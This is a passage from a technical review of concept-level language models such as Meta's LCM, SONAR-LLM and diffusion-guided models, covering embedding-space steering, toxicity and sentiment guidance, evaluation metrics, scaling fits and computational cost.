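*Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (Shardlow, 2025) is the most thorough test of an edit in SONAR space. A small network with 4.2 million parameters takes the SONAR vector of a complicated sentence and predicts the vector of a simpler version. SONAR's decoder then turns the predicted vector into text. The network learned from about 488,000 pairs of sentences, nearly all from the ordinary and Simple English editions of Wikipedia.

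As intended, the edit lowered the reading level on a standard test set, from a US school grade of 11.7 to 8.3, close to the 8.2 of simplifications written by people. A system based on GPT-3.5 lowered it only to 9.0, but its output was much closer in meaning to the human versions, scoring 0.73 against 0.59 on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity. The GPT-3.5 system also scored higher on keeping the words that people had kept, with 58.1 against 40.8.

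Encoding and decoding can't explain most of this loss. When Shardlow decoded unchanged vectors of the same kind of sentences, the reading level changed by less than a tenth of a grade and the similarity to the originals was 0.92. The squared-error training objective may be partly responsible, because a sentence usually has several good simplifications and the objective favours their average, as in Base-LCM.

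Shardlow also applied the network, which was trained only on English pairs, to German and Spanish sentences. SARI compares the words a system adds, keeps and deletes with those in human simplifications. The network's SARI score was 37.2 for German, close to its 38.1 for English, but only 26.0 for Spanish. The Spanish sentences came from clinical trial announcements and the German ones from the web, so the subject may affect the score as much as the language does. The German result is still some evidence that one direction can work in several languages, which an edit to the words couldn't do.

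### Why a small step can change the meaning

An overseer who changes a vector in small steps may see no effect for a while and then a sudden one, because the decoder has to choose whole tokens. Suppose the decoder's scores for "closed" and "reopened" are 2.1 and 1.9, and moving the vector in some direction gradually raises the score for "reopened". If the decoder always picks the likeliest token, the text stays the same until "reopened" overtakes "closed", and then the sentence means the opposite. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) found a similar effect in a different vector space, where other vectors within some radius of each sentence's vector made the language model write the same sentence.

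Every token depends on the same vector, so moving the vector to change one word shifts the probabilities of all the others. The new word can also alter the words after it. In a text editor, by contrast, changing "closed" to "reopened" doesn't affect a town's name in the same sentence.

Keeping the step short doesn't guarantee a small change in meaning. The funding example from Kersting and colleagues, with cosine similarities of 0.98 for the reversed meaning and 0.96 for the harmless rewording, shows this in terms of distance. If the vectors have the same length, the distance between them as a share of that length is

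$$\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert} = \sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$$

where $\cos\theta$ is the cosine similarity. The harmless rewording moved the vector by 28% of its length, and the reversal of meaning moved it by only 20%. The direction of a step matters more than its size, and the fragility of numbers and identifiers means that even a random step can damage them.

The overseer can decode the moved vector and read the result before LCM continues. Encoding that text again would also be sensible, so that LCM continues from the vector of a real sentence. But then the overseer has replaced one sentence with another, and the arithmetic has only helped draft the replacement. A token-level model could also draft it if asked to rewrite the sentence.

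### Guiding a proposal for the whole continuation

A diffusion model also lets people push the vector while the model is still generating it, so that later steps can correct some of the damage. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022) used a classifier this way to control features of a text ranging from its content to its grammatical structure. *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* (Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to a vector that describes a whole continuation.

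Their model, DGLM, first embeds the prompt with the Sentence-T5 encoder. A diffusion network then starts from noise and, over 50 steps, produces an embedding of a possible continuation, which they call a semantic proposal. A small transformer converts the proposal into eight vectors. A token-level model takes the prompt and these vectors, which it treats as extra words, and writes the continuation. The researchers trained the token-level model with the embedding of the real continuation as the proposal, so it learned to use the information in proposals. They added noise to these embeddings so that the model would tolerate imperfect proposals.

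To steer the text, the researchers train a simple classifier on sentence embeddings, for example to recognise negative sentiment. It computes the probability that an embedding $x$ has the attribute:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\cdot x+b)}}, \qquad \nabla_x \log p(x) = \bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)\,a$$

The expression on the right is the gradient, the direction in which the logarithm of the probability rises fastest. It always points along $a$, so the classifier pushes the estimate of the finished proposal in a fixed direction, much as adding a sentiment vector would. The push weakens as the probability rises, from $0.9a$ at a probability of 0.1 to $0.01a$ at 0.99. The actual program averages over 32 points around each estimate because the early estimates are unreliable. A guidance scale $s$ multiplies the push. Between pushes, the diffusion network draws the vector back toward embeddings that suit the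 prompt, whereas nothing corrects a vector after plain addition.

The researchers tested DGLM on 5,000 neutral prompts for each task, with 25 continuations per prompt. Separate systems judged the results, so the classifier that guided the text didn't also grade it. DExperts, the strongest earlier method in most of these tests, steers a model with smaller language models fine-tuned on desirable and undesirable text. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, and how many continuations were positive when the target sentiment was negative. Another language model, OLMo-1B, computed the perplexity.

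| Model | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Positive continuations (target: negative) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25.4% | 34.4 | 62.1% | 53.6 |
| DExperts | 2.2% | 36.0 | 8.2% | 61.7 |
| DGLM, no guidance | 21.8% | 28.8 | 69.4% | 35.6 |
| DGLM, $s=5$ | 2.5% | 30.7 | 29.7% | 34.6 |
| DGLM, $s=20$ | 0.5% | 38.2 | 11.2% | 33.3 |
| DGLM, $s=100$ | – | – | 4.8% | 32.8 |

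Moderate guidance removes most of the toxicity and raises perplexity by only 7%, but the strongest setting raises it by a third. For sentiment, perplexity falls as guidance gets stronger. When the target was positive, it fell from 35.6 to 24.3 at a scale of 100, while the share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.868 to 0.821. Lower perplexity doesn't necessarily mean better text, because stock phrases are easy to predict. Stronger sentiment guidance seems to reduce variety more than fluency.

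Lovelace and colleagues also measured how closely the text follows the proposal. They embedded the finished text and compared it with the proposal on a scale where unrelated texts score about 0 and a perfect match scores 100. With the usual settings, the score was 58.5. When they replaced the proposal with pure noise before the writing stage, the score was still 36.7, because a text that fits the prompt will resemble any proposal that fits the same prompt. The proposal therefore has a clear influence but doesn't fully determine the text.

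Two classifiers, one for topic and one for sentiment, could also guide a proposal together, but the only evidence given is examples. One continuation that was supposed to be negative and about technology reads "provide a technical review of the software, including its capabilities". The rest is similarly neutral in tone, although the prompt makes the continuation a refusal.

### Stop, think, write

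In DGLM, the diffusion network receives the prompt only as a single embedding. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces STAR-LDM, in which the token-level model, GPT-2 Large, takes part in the diffusion. STAR-LDM reads the prompt, then stops to generate a Sentence-T5 embedding of the continuation in 50 steps. At each step, a small transformer turns the noisy embedding into eight vectors, GPT-2 Large processes them along with the full prompt, and a second small transformer uses the output to make a cleaner estimate of the embedding. GPT-2 Large then writes the continuation, guided by the finished embedding.

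The researchers tested the prompt "I went to the carnival and" with two continuations, one about winning a goldfish and one about getting lost among mirrors and eating funnel cake. They compared the probability of each word when the model had the continuation's embedding with its probability when the model had only noise. The embedding raised the probability most for words specific to each story, such as "ring toss", "mirrors" and "Flash", the goldfish's name. Changing the embedding changes what the model is likely to write over a stretch of text, so the embedding meets the causal test for a plan better than anything Barrault and colleagues report for LPCM. But both embeddings came from finished texts, so a user who wanted to steer with them would first have to write the continuation, or find out whether the embedding of a short outline works as well.

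To steer STAR-LDM, Lovelace and colleagues replaced DGLM's linear classifier with a small network trained on embeddings at every noise level. The network can score the noisy vector directly, though less accurately when there is a lot of noise. They tested sentiment and toxicity on 1,000 prompts each, with ten continuations per prompt. At a guidance scale of 2, the positive-sentiment score exceeded 0.95 with little loss of fluency. When they steered toward negative sentiment, almost none of the text was positive, and its perplexity was lower than that of unguided GPT-2 Large. STAR-LDM's text was also more varied than DExperts' at the same level of control.

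These are the best results for steering through an embedding of upcoming text, but they cover only broad attributes of short passages. The training texts had at most 96 tokens in DGLM and 128 in STAR-LDM, including the prompt. Neither paper checks whether the guidance changed anything it shouldn't have. If guidance turned a friendly review of one restaurant into a hostile review of another, it would still count as a success in their tests. Both papers also compare their results with other guidance methods, not with a capable model told to be negative.

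An overseer would also have trouble reading these proposals, because Sentence-T5 doesn't come with a decoder and the token-level model always writes from the proposal and the prompt together. By contrast, SONAR can decode LPCM's plan concepts, but nobody has shown that changing them steers the text.

The method could work in LCM, because its diffusion models also estimate a clean vector at each step and a classifier could shift that estimate toward the desired attribute. The attribute would probably show up more reliably in the text, since SONAR's decoder receives no prompt alongside the vector. Any damage to the vector would also show up more for the same reason.

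### How to measure steerability

A test of steerability has to measure unintended changes as well as the intended one. Work on token-level models offers some ways to do this. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), which changes the tense and aspect of sentences, counts steering as successful only if the output isn't degenerate, and it scores selectivity separately. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) scores each response from 0 to 4 for the target concept, for following the original instruction and for fluency, then takes the harmonic mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 2 but an ordinary average of 3, so strong control can't make up for ruined text. The paper also includes a baseline that prompts the model instead of changing its activations.

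To test steering in a concept-level model, researchers could use LPCM, which would be the best choice because it has both sentence vectors and plan concepts. For comparison, they would train a token-level model of the same size on the same documents and fine-tune it to follow instructions. The test would use several hundred story openings, each with one requested change and a list of facts that should stay the same. In the flood story, the request might be that the next paragraph describes an evacuation instead of a recovery, while the bridge stays closed and the pupils stay at home.

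The researchers would then make the change in several ways:

1. Move the next sentence's vector toward sentences about evacuations.
2. Replace the plan concept with the encoding of "The town evacuates".
3. Insert a sentence about the evacuation into the text and let each model continue.
4. Tell the token-level model in words to write about an evacuation.

LPCM would run with and without each edit from the same starting noise. As a control, the researchers would also move the edited vector by the same distance in a random direction. People who don't know which method produced a text would judge whether the requested change occurred, whether each listed fact survived and whether the text was fluent. A simple score for a vector edit is then

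$$\text{steerability} = P(\text{success}\mid\text{edit}) - P(\text{success}\mid\text{random move})$$

where success means a fluent text with the requested change and every listed fact intact. The token-level model has no random move, so its success rate with the instruction would be compared with its rate without one.

Step size matters as much here as it did for sentiment, so the researchers should try several step sizes and compare the methods at settings where the requested change occurs equally often. The better method is the one that then preserves more of the listed facts. They should also test different kinds of request, such as a gloomier tone, a new event and a single corrected detail. Guidance has worked for tone, but SONAR's decoder is least reliable on single details, which are also the easiest changes to request in words.

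For the plan concept, the judges would score each sentence of the new paragraph separately. If only the first sentence mentioned the evacuation and the rest returned to the recovery, the plan concept would be steering only one sentence, and an overseer could do that just as well by typing the sentence directly.

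## How well do these models write compared with token-level models?

Being able to read and edit a model's vectors is less useful if the model writes badly. A fair test compares a concept-level model with a token-level model of about the same size, trained on the same data. Barrault and colleagues ran this kind of test with their smaller LCMs, but compared their 7-billion-parameter LCM with published models trained on other data. *SONAR-LLM* adds matched tests on children's stories and news summaries.

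### How the scores work

Most of these comparisons use ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording of a text matches a reference. A program finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. If this sequence has $\ell$ words and the two texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = 100\times\frac{2\,\ell}{m+n}$$

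Suppose the reference summary is "The town closed the bridge after the river rose." The sentence "The town has shut the bridge because of flooding" means almost the same but has only four words in common with it, in the same order, so it scores 44. "The town closed the school after the river rose" scores 89, although it gets the main fact wrong. Extra length also lowers the score, so a summary that repeats the reference exactly and then adds a nine-word sentence scores only 67.

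Barrault and colleagues also evaluated the 7-billion-parameter model with classifiers that other researchers had trained to judge text. The fluency score is the average probability that a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The attribution score is the probability that the source supports everything in the summary, and the coverage score is the probability that the summary captures the source's main ideas.

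### The matched test on short stories

Meta compared its 1.6-billion-parameter LCMs with smaLlama, a token-level model with 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers trained all the models on the same educational web pages and fine-tuned them on the same kind of synthetic stories. On new story prompts, smaLlama scored 34.88 on ROUGE-L, compared with 33.64 for Two-Tower and 33.40 for One-Tower, the two diffusion LCMs.

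For coherence, smaLlama scored 0.984, One-Tower 0.968 and Two-Tower 0.938. Barrault and colleagues describe the diffusion models as on par with smaLlama here, but their scale makes good texts look more alike than they are. They converted each raw score $x$ from the coherence classifier into a number between 0 and 1 with a function of the form

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/3}}$$

which compresses differences near either end. Reversing it gives raw scores of about 12.4 for smaLlama, 10.2 for One-Tower, 8.1 for Two-Tower and −0.2 for Base-LCM. (These are approximate if the researchers averaged the scores after converting them.) On the raw scale, smaLlama's lead over Two-Tower is half as large as Two-Tower's lead over Base-LCM, which is hardly "on par".

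Because the classifier was trained on shuffled documents, it can also give a high score to text whose sentences are in a natural order but make little sense. In the later plan-concept experiment, Llama-3.1-8B rated the coherence of stories by a One-Tower LCM at an average of only 2.74 out of 5. That LCM was trained on a different mix of data, but the large difference between the two results suggests that the classifier is lenient.

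### News summaries at 7 billion parameters

The 7-billion-parameter LCM is a Two-Tower model trained on 2.7 trillion tokens of text, or about 142 billion sentences. Barrault and colleagues fine-tuned it to follow instructions, then compared its summaries of news articles with those of instruction-tuned models of similar size from Meta, Mistral and Google. The results for XSum, where the reference summary is usually a single sentence, were as follows.

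| Source of the summary | ROUGE-L | Fluency | Attribution | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 100 | 0.987 | 0.352 | 0.418 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.35 | 0.941 | 0.687 | 0.658 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.22 | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.621 |
| Gemma-7B | 18.20 | 0.769 | 0.546 | 0.446 |
| LCM, 7B | 23.71 | 0.683 | 0.358 | 0.284 |

LCM has the highest ROUGE-L score of the four models, meaning its wording is the closest to the references, but it scores lowest on every other metric. Its lead may have little to do with better summaries. If the other models wrote two or three sentences where the reference has one, their ROUGE-L scores would be lower even if every sentence was accurate. LCM could also have learned the references' style during fine-tuning, if its instruction data included similar news summaries.

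On CNN/DailyMail, where the summaries usually run to several sentences, the ranking is similar.

| Source of the summary | ROUGE-L | Fluency | Attribution | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 100 | 0.850 | 0.683 | 0.586 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.97 | 0.973 | 0.763 | 0.692 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.06 | 0.972 | 0.780 | 0.676 |
| Gemma-7B | 31.14 | 0.963 | 0.740 | 0.560 |
| LCM, 7B | 36.47 | 0.767 | 0.723 | 0.459 |

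T5-3B has a slightly higher ROUGE-L score, 37.56. It is an older, smaller model that the researchers included because it had been fine-tuned for this dataset.

Barrault and colleagues point out that human summaries also score below the token-level models, and suggest that the classifiers may favour machine-written text. Only some of the scores support this.

The fluency classifier plausibly penalises human writing on CNN/DailyMail, where human summaries score 0.850 and the token-level models score at least 0.963. On XSum, however, human summaries have the highest fluency score, 0.987. The classifier is therefore not penalising human writing there, and LCM's lower score presumably reflects real faults in its sentences.

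On XSum, LCM's summaries and the human-written reference summaries get almost the same attribution score (0.358 and 0.352), far below Llama's. The low score for the reference summaries may be accurate, because they are the opening sentences of BBC articles and often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. The journalist knows those facts from reporting the story, but LCM has only the article, so a fact it adds is more likely to be invented.

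Coverage is the hardest result to explain by classifier bias, because LCM scores well below the human summaries on both datasets. LCM's summaries are also machine-written, so a general bias toward machine text should have raised their scores. To explain the result, the bias would have to favor something specific to token-level models, such as very predictable phrasing.

LCM copies about as little from its source as human writers do. On XSum, 10.6% of the source's three-word sequences reappear in LCM's summaries, compared with 10.8% for people and 18.6% for Llama. LCM also repeats itself less than the token-level models on both datasets. Some of this probably comes from SONAR's tendency to paraphrase, which makes summaries more original but raises the risk of changing a fact.

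### Long documents and open-ended writing

Barrault and colleagues also tested summaries of 249 documents, each about 5,000 words long, with requested lengths of 5%, 10% and 20% of the document.

| Requested length | Actual length, LCM | Actual length, Llama | ROUGE-L, LCM | ROUGE-L, Llama | Attribution, LCM | Attribution, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 26.9 | 37.7 | 0.628 | 0.488 |
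| 10% | 8.9% | 12.8% | 29.4 | 42.9 | 0.623 | 0.486 |
| 20% | 14.0% | 17.9% | 31.7 | 46.9 | 0.613 | 0.485 |

Llama's ROUGE-L scores are 11 to 15 points higher than LCM's, while Mistral and Gemma did about as badly as LCM or worse. The researchers suggest that Llama may have seen these documents in training, or that Mistral and Gemma struggle with long inputs. LCM had seen few long documents in training. When asked for summaries 20% as long as the source, it also wrote much less than requested, which limits how much of the reference it could match. Its summaries are better supported by the source than Llama's but leave out more, with coverage scores of about 0.19 compared with 0.31.

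In summary expansion, the models do the reverse and turn a short news summary into a long article. The researchers wanted fluent, meaningful additions rather than a reconstruction of the original article, so ROUGE-L is of little use here and fluency is more informative. On CNN/DailyMail, LCM scored 0.474 for fluency, compared with 0.844 for Llama and more than 0.95 for Mistral and Gemma. On average, the classifier gave LCM's sentences a slightly higher probability of being unacceptable than acceptable. On XSum, LCM scored 0.603 and Llama 0.898, but Gemma scored only 0.116 and repeated itself a lot.

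The build-up of small errors over a long text can't alone explain LCM's low fluency when it expands summaries. Its longest document summaries have about 1,000 tokens, twice as many as its expanded CNN/DailyMail articles, yet their fluency is 0.779. A model that expands a summary has to invent most of what it writes, whereas a summariser can base each sentence on the source. The next sentence is therefore much less certain in expansion, and this uncertainty makes its vector hard to predict.

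### Summaries in other languages

LCM was trained only on English, but SONAR can encode and decode 200 languages. To test whether LCM's skills carry over to other languages, Barrault and colleagues scored it on 42 languages from XLSum, a set of news articles and summaries. InfoQ (2025) reported that LCM outperformed Llama-3.1-8B on this test.

Over the six XLSum languages that both models officially support, LCM averaged 20.2 on ROUGE-L and Llama averaged 19.7. Almost all of that gap comes from English, where LCM scored 23.5 and Llama scored 20.7. Over the other five languages (French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai), both models averaged about 19.5, a tie after rounding, although the paper concludes that LCM outperforms Llama on the average over supported foreign languages.

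A tie is still impressive for a model that never trained on those languages. LCM also scored above 20 in Burmese, Hausa, Welsh and Southern Pashto, and 30.4 in Vietnamese. Comparing scores between languages is risky, because ROUGE-L depends on how a program splits each language into words. Barrault and colleagues report only ROUGE-L here, so it is unclear whether LCM has the same fluency and coverage problems in other languages as in English.

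### SONAR-LLM and the token-level model

*SONAR-LLM* compares four kinds of model on TinyStories, at five sizes and with three training runs each. The researchers gave each model the first two sentences of 512 stories and had GPT-4o rate the continuations. The table shows the average ratings, out of 10, for the largest models.

| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Coherence | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
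| Token-level | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Diffusion LCM | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Squared-error LCM | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The token-level model has 900 million parameters, including its token embeddings, while the matching SONAR-LLM trains about 700 million and also uses SONAR's frozen encoder and decoder.

SONAR-LLM can write sentences that are grammatical and on topic but whose details don't fit together. In one sample story, a girl called Lily wants to bake a cake for a friend, so she "went to the store to mix cake, flour, and sugar". She later puts the cake in the oven, and when it is done she takes it out of the house.

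SONAR-LLM comes much closer to the token-level model when it writes only one sentence. Given the first two sentences of a story, both models score 39.4 on ROUGE-L for the next sentence. Given half the story, SONAR-LLM scores 35.2 and the token-level model 35.7. ROUGE-L could miss a difference in quality, since a good sentence may share few words with the real one. But if the two models are about equal at single sentences, the gap in whole stories must come from having to continue from their own output.

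The researchers also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on textbook-style text, Wikipedia and news, including the training articles and summaries from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, the token-level model scored 20.2 on ROUGE-L, SONAR-LLM 18.5 and the diffusion LCM 12.0. The researchers call SONAR-LLM's result comparable to the token-level model's, which is fair because the 1.7-point gap is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

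The gap is clearer on CNN/DailyMail, where the best token-level result was 19.3, SONAR-LLM scored 15.5 and the diffusion LCM scored 10.1. On METEOR, another measure of matching words, the token-level model scored 16.9 and SONAR-LLM 10.0. The researchers note that CNN/DailyMail favours summaries that take phrases directly from the article. A token-level model can copy a phrase word for word, but SONAR-LLM has to reproduce it from a sentence vector.

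### Do larger models close the gap?

To see how each kind of model improves with size, the researchers behind *SONAR-LLM* fitted a curve to its loss on unseen stories:

$$L(N) = a\,N^{-\alpha} + b$$

Here $N$ is the number of trainable parameters and $b$ is the loss that the model would approach if $N$ grew without limit. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly the loss above $b$ shrinks as $N$ grows. For example, with an exponent of 0.596, doubling the parameters reduces the loss above $b$ by 34%.

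| Model | $\alpha$ | $b$ | What the loss measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | 0.724 | 1.04 | Probability of the correct tokens |
| SONAR-LLM | 0.596 | 1.70 | Probability of the correct tokens |
| Squared-error LCM | 0.525 | 199 | Squared error of a vector predicted from context |
| Diffusion LCM | 0.515 | 84.1 | Squared error of a vector estimated from context and a noisy copy |

The values of $b$ for the two LCMs can't be compared with the other two, because a squared distance and a probability are different quantities. The two LCMs' values can't be compared with each other either, because the diffusion LCM receives a noisy copy of the answer. This makes its task easier, so its lower loss doesn't show that it writes better.

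The token-level model and SONAR-LLM have the same type of loss, but the values are directly comparable only if both models split text into the same tokens. If they do, the fits predict that SONAR-LLM would not catch up on TinyStories at any size, because its loss would level off at 1.70 and the token-level model's at 1.04.

The token-level model also appears to improve faster with size, but this may be because the researchers included its token embeddings in the parameter count. The embeddings make up about 28 million of the 39 million parameters in the smallest model but only about 200 million of the 900 million in the largest. Without them, the models range from 11 million to 700 million parameters, the same as SONAR-LLM. The same improvement in loss then corresponds to a larger proportional increase in size, and the exponent falls to about 0.55, slightly below SONAR-LLM's.

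Each fit uses models of only five sizes, all below a billion parameters and trained on simple stories, so none of these curves is a good guide to how a model with 70 billion parameters would perform.

### Why does diffusion LCM look so much weaker outside Meta?

In Meta's tests, diffusion LCMs almost matched smaLlama on stories and beat Llama on ROUGE-L for news summaries. *SONAR-LLM* used Meta's training code but found that diffusion LCMs did much worse than the token-level model on both tasks. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

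The results probably depend a good deal on how the stories were judged. Meta's main comparison used ROUGE-L and the lenient coherence classifier, while *SONAR-LLM* used a language model as the judge. When Barrault and colleagues also used a language model, their LCM got mediocre scores too.

The amount of training also differs. Meta trained its 1.6-billion-parameter models on about 57 billion sentence vectors and its 7-billion-parameter model on more. Four passes over a collection of short children's stories provide only a small fraction of that. A diffusion model may need more data than the others because it has to learn to remove every level of noise.

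Diffusion LCMs also depend on more settings than the other models, including the guidance scale, the starting noise and the noise schedule. Meta tuned settings like these for its own models and data, and the best values may be different for a small model that writes simple stories. *SONAR-LLM* tried two learning rates for each kind of model and chose the one with the lower loss, but for the diffusion LCM a lower loss doesn't always mean better text. In Meta's tests, the noise schedule that brought predictions closest to the true sentence also produced text that fitted the context less well.

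For news summaries, the results also depend on which models are compared. *SONAR-LLM* compared models that had all been trained on summaries from XSum and CNN/DailyMail, so they had the same chance to learn the style that ROUGE-L rewards. Meta compared LCM with general-purpose models whose developers had not necessarily aimed for that style.

Both sets of results may therefore be correct for their own test conditions. Having GPT-4o rate stories by Meta's LCM and smaLlama would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring.

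### Computation

With 20 tokens per sentence, a transformer that works on sentences instead of tokens compares 1/400 as many pairs. But this comparison, called attention, is only part of the computation, and a small part for short texts. Most of the rest comes from passing each token or vector through the model's layers, which takes about two operations per parameter.

A token-level model with $P$ parameters therefore needs about $2Pn$ operations to write a sentence of $n$ tokens. A diffusion LCM needs about $2\times 40\times P_d$, where $P_d$ is the number of parameters in its denoiser and 40 is the number of steps. Leaving out attention, encoding and decoding, LCM needs less computation only if

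$$n > 40\,\frac{P_d}{P}$$

If the denoiser had half as many parameters as the token-level model, sentences would have to be longer than 20 tokens for LCM to use less compute. Guidance could double this minimum length because it requires two estimates at every step. LCM uses much less compute to read than to write, since existing sentences don't have to be denoised.

Barrault and colleagues compared LCM with Llama2-7B using a fuller calculation that includes attention, encoding and decoding. They found that Llama needs less computation only when sentences are about 10 tokens or shorter, and that LCM's advantage grows with the length of the text. This is more favourable to LCM than the rough estimate above, probably in part because attention requires a lot of computation in Llama when texts are long. LCM's computation also depends on the number of sentences, so it needs more for 200 tokens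 split into ten sentences than for 200 tokens split into five.

SONAR-LLM avoids the 40 steps, and its paper puts the break-even point at about 4,096 tokens. The paper assumes 60 tokens per sentence, so the number of attention pairs falls by a factor of 3,600 instead of 400. Beyond that point, it calculates that total computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, up to a million tokens.

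All these calculations compare models that are the same size but don't write equally well. If a token-level model half the size of a concept-level model wrote equally good text, comparing those two would be fairer, and the smaller token-level model would need about half as much computation as the full-size one. The calculations also count operations, not time. LCM can decode all the sentences of a text at once after it has predicted the vectors, so it could finish sooner than a token-level model that performs the same number of operations.

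### What causes the gap in quality?

Barrault and colleagues attribute LCM's weaknesses partly to an embedding space that Meta built for translation, the next sentence being more uncertain than the next token, and a diffusion loss that doesn't compare right answers with wrong ones. They expect matching the leading models to take better data, more fine-tuning and more than 70 billion parameters.

The ratings on TinyStories help separate these causes. The diffusion LCM scores 2.9 for coherence and SONAR-LLM scores 6.0, although both use the same frozen encoder and decoder. The way the model learns to predict vectors therefore accounts for about 3 of the 5 points between the diffusion LCM and the token-level model. Some of the other 2 points could come from SONAR's vectors or from any other difference between SONAR-LLM and a token-level model.

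The decoder is probably not the main problem in ordinary prose, because training it together with SONAR-LLM's transformer didn't noticeably improve news summaries. The encoder doesn't have to lose much information either, at least with Meta's newer embeddings. Janeiro and colleagues trained a model to reproduce long documents from their sentence vectors, and it recovered nearly every word (99.7 BLEU) on 100 documents averaging 6,725 characters.

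Janeiro and colleagues then built Spectrum, a model that reads a document as sentence vectors but writes its answers token by token. It adds 6.5 billion parameters to Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller Llama model, and was trained only on English. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on tests that use documents in many languages.

| Model | Reading comprehension | Topics of short texts | Categories of Bible verses |
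|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.0 | 65.7 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 | 66.1 | 24.2 |
| Spectrum | 61.9 | 80.0 | 36.9 |

Spectrum's training data included English examples from both classification tests but not from the reading comprehension test. This may explain part of its lead in classification. Janeiro and colleagues calculate that Spectrum needs two to six times less computation than Llama models for long documents with answers of moderate length. An early version was somewhat worse than Llama 3.2 3B at choosing the right ending for an English passage.

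This suggests that a model can read from sentence vectors without losing much, though none of it tests how well Spectrum writes. Predicting the vectors seems harder, and Spectrum avoids that by writing in tokens. The drawback is that Spectrum doesn't produce a vector for its next sentence that an overseer could read or edit in advance.

Predicting vectors also lets small errors persist. A token-level model always picks a token from its vocabulary, so a slight error in its probabilities often doesn't change the text. LCM and SONAR-LLM pass on any error in the predicted vector, and because they were trained on the vectors of real sentences, they were not trained to continue from flawed ones. This would explain why SONAR-LLM does well on the next sentence but worse on whole stories. It also fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that re-encoding decoded text improved their model's results in mathematics.

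Researchers could test the explanation by re-encoding SONAR-LLM's sentences as it writes a story and checking whether GPT-4o's coherence ratings rise from 6.0 toward 8.1.

### Replication and missing tests

Meta published LCM's training code but never released the trained model, according to Musacchio, Siciliani and Basile (2026), in *Mimir*. Anyone who wants to repeat its tests has to train a new one. Musacchio and colleagues trained one with 1.6 billion parameters, following Meta's Two-Tower recipe but using 38.9 billion sentences in 46 languages, 45% of them English. Training took about a month on 16 A100 GPUs.

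They wanted to know if an LCM understands other languages better when it trains on them. When they compared English sentences with their translations in a public collection, the average cosine similarity of the SONAR vectors was below 0.90 for every language. An LCM trained only on English might therefore do less well with a French prompt than with the same prompt in English. (The collection may also contain imperfect translations, which would lower the similarity.)

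Decoding and re-encoding Mimir's predictions brought them closer to the true next sentence on web pages, Wikipedia articles and European laws. Musacchio and colleagues take this as evidence that the decoder can turn the predictions into coherent sentences. But a smaller average distance to the true sentence is only weak evidence that the decoded text reads well.

They compared Mimir with Qwen3 1.7B, a more recent token-level model, using ROUGE-L to score summaries and answers to questions about a passage. They fine-tuned Mimir in four ways, with English or multilingual instructions and with or without the training examples for these two tasks. The versions without those examples give the fairer comparison, since they show how well Mimir does on tasks it hasn't been fine-tuned on. But the two models were trained on different data, so a difference in scores wouldn't show which architecture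 is better. Qwen3 1.7B is also small, and none of the papers discussed here compares a concept-level model with a leading model of 2026.

Concept-level models also haven't had many of the tests that developers routinely run on token-level ones. An online summary, *Distillation of Meta's Large Concept Models Paper*, calls it disappointing that Meta didn't use standard benchmarks such as MMLU, which tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Barrault and colleagues say they concentrated on generating long texts because this is the main challenge for LCM. They don't report results for mathematics or programming either, although they expect LCM to struggle with numbers and code.

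Multiple-choice tests would be simple to run on SONAR-LLM because it can compute a probability for each answer, as a token-level model does. LCM could choose the answer whose embedding is closest to its predicted vector, but many wrong answers differ from the right one only in a name or number, and SONAR often places such sentences close together. SONAR-LLM was tested on finding a number in a long text, but there is no token-level result to compare with, so the test doesn't show how much worse concept-level models are at exact details.

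The quality scores for LCM and SONAR-LLM also come entirely from programs. *SONAR-LLM* acknowledges that GPT-4o has its own biases and that ratings by people would make the evaluation more complete. Human judges could also settle whether LCM's summaries are less fluent than Llama's or whether the classifiers score them too low.
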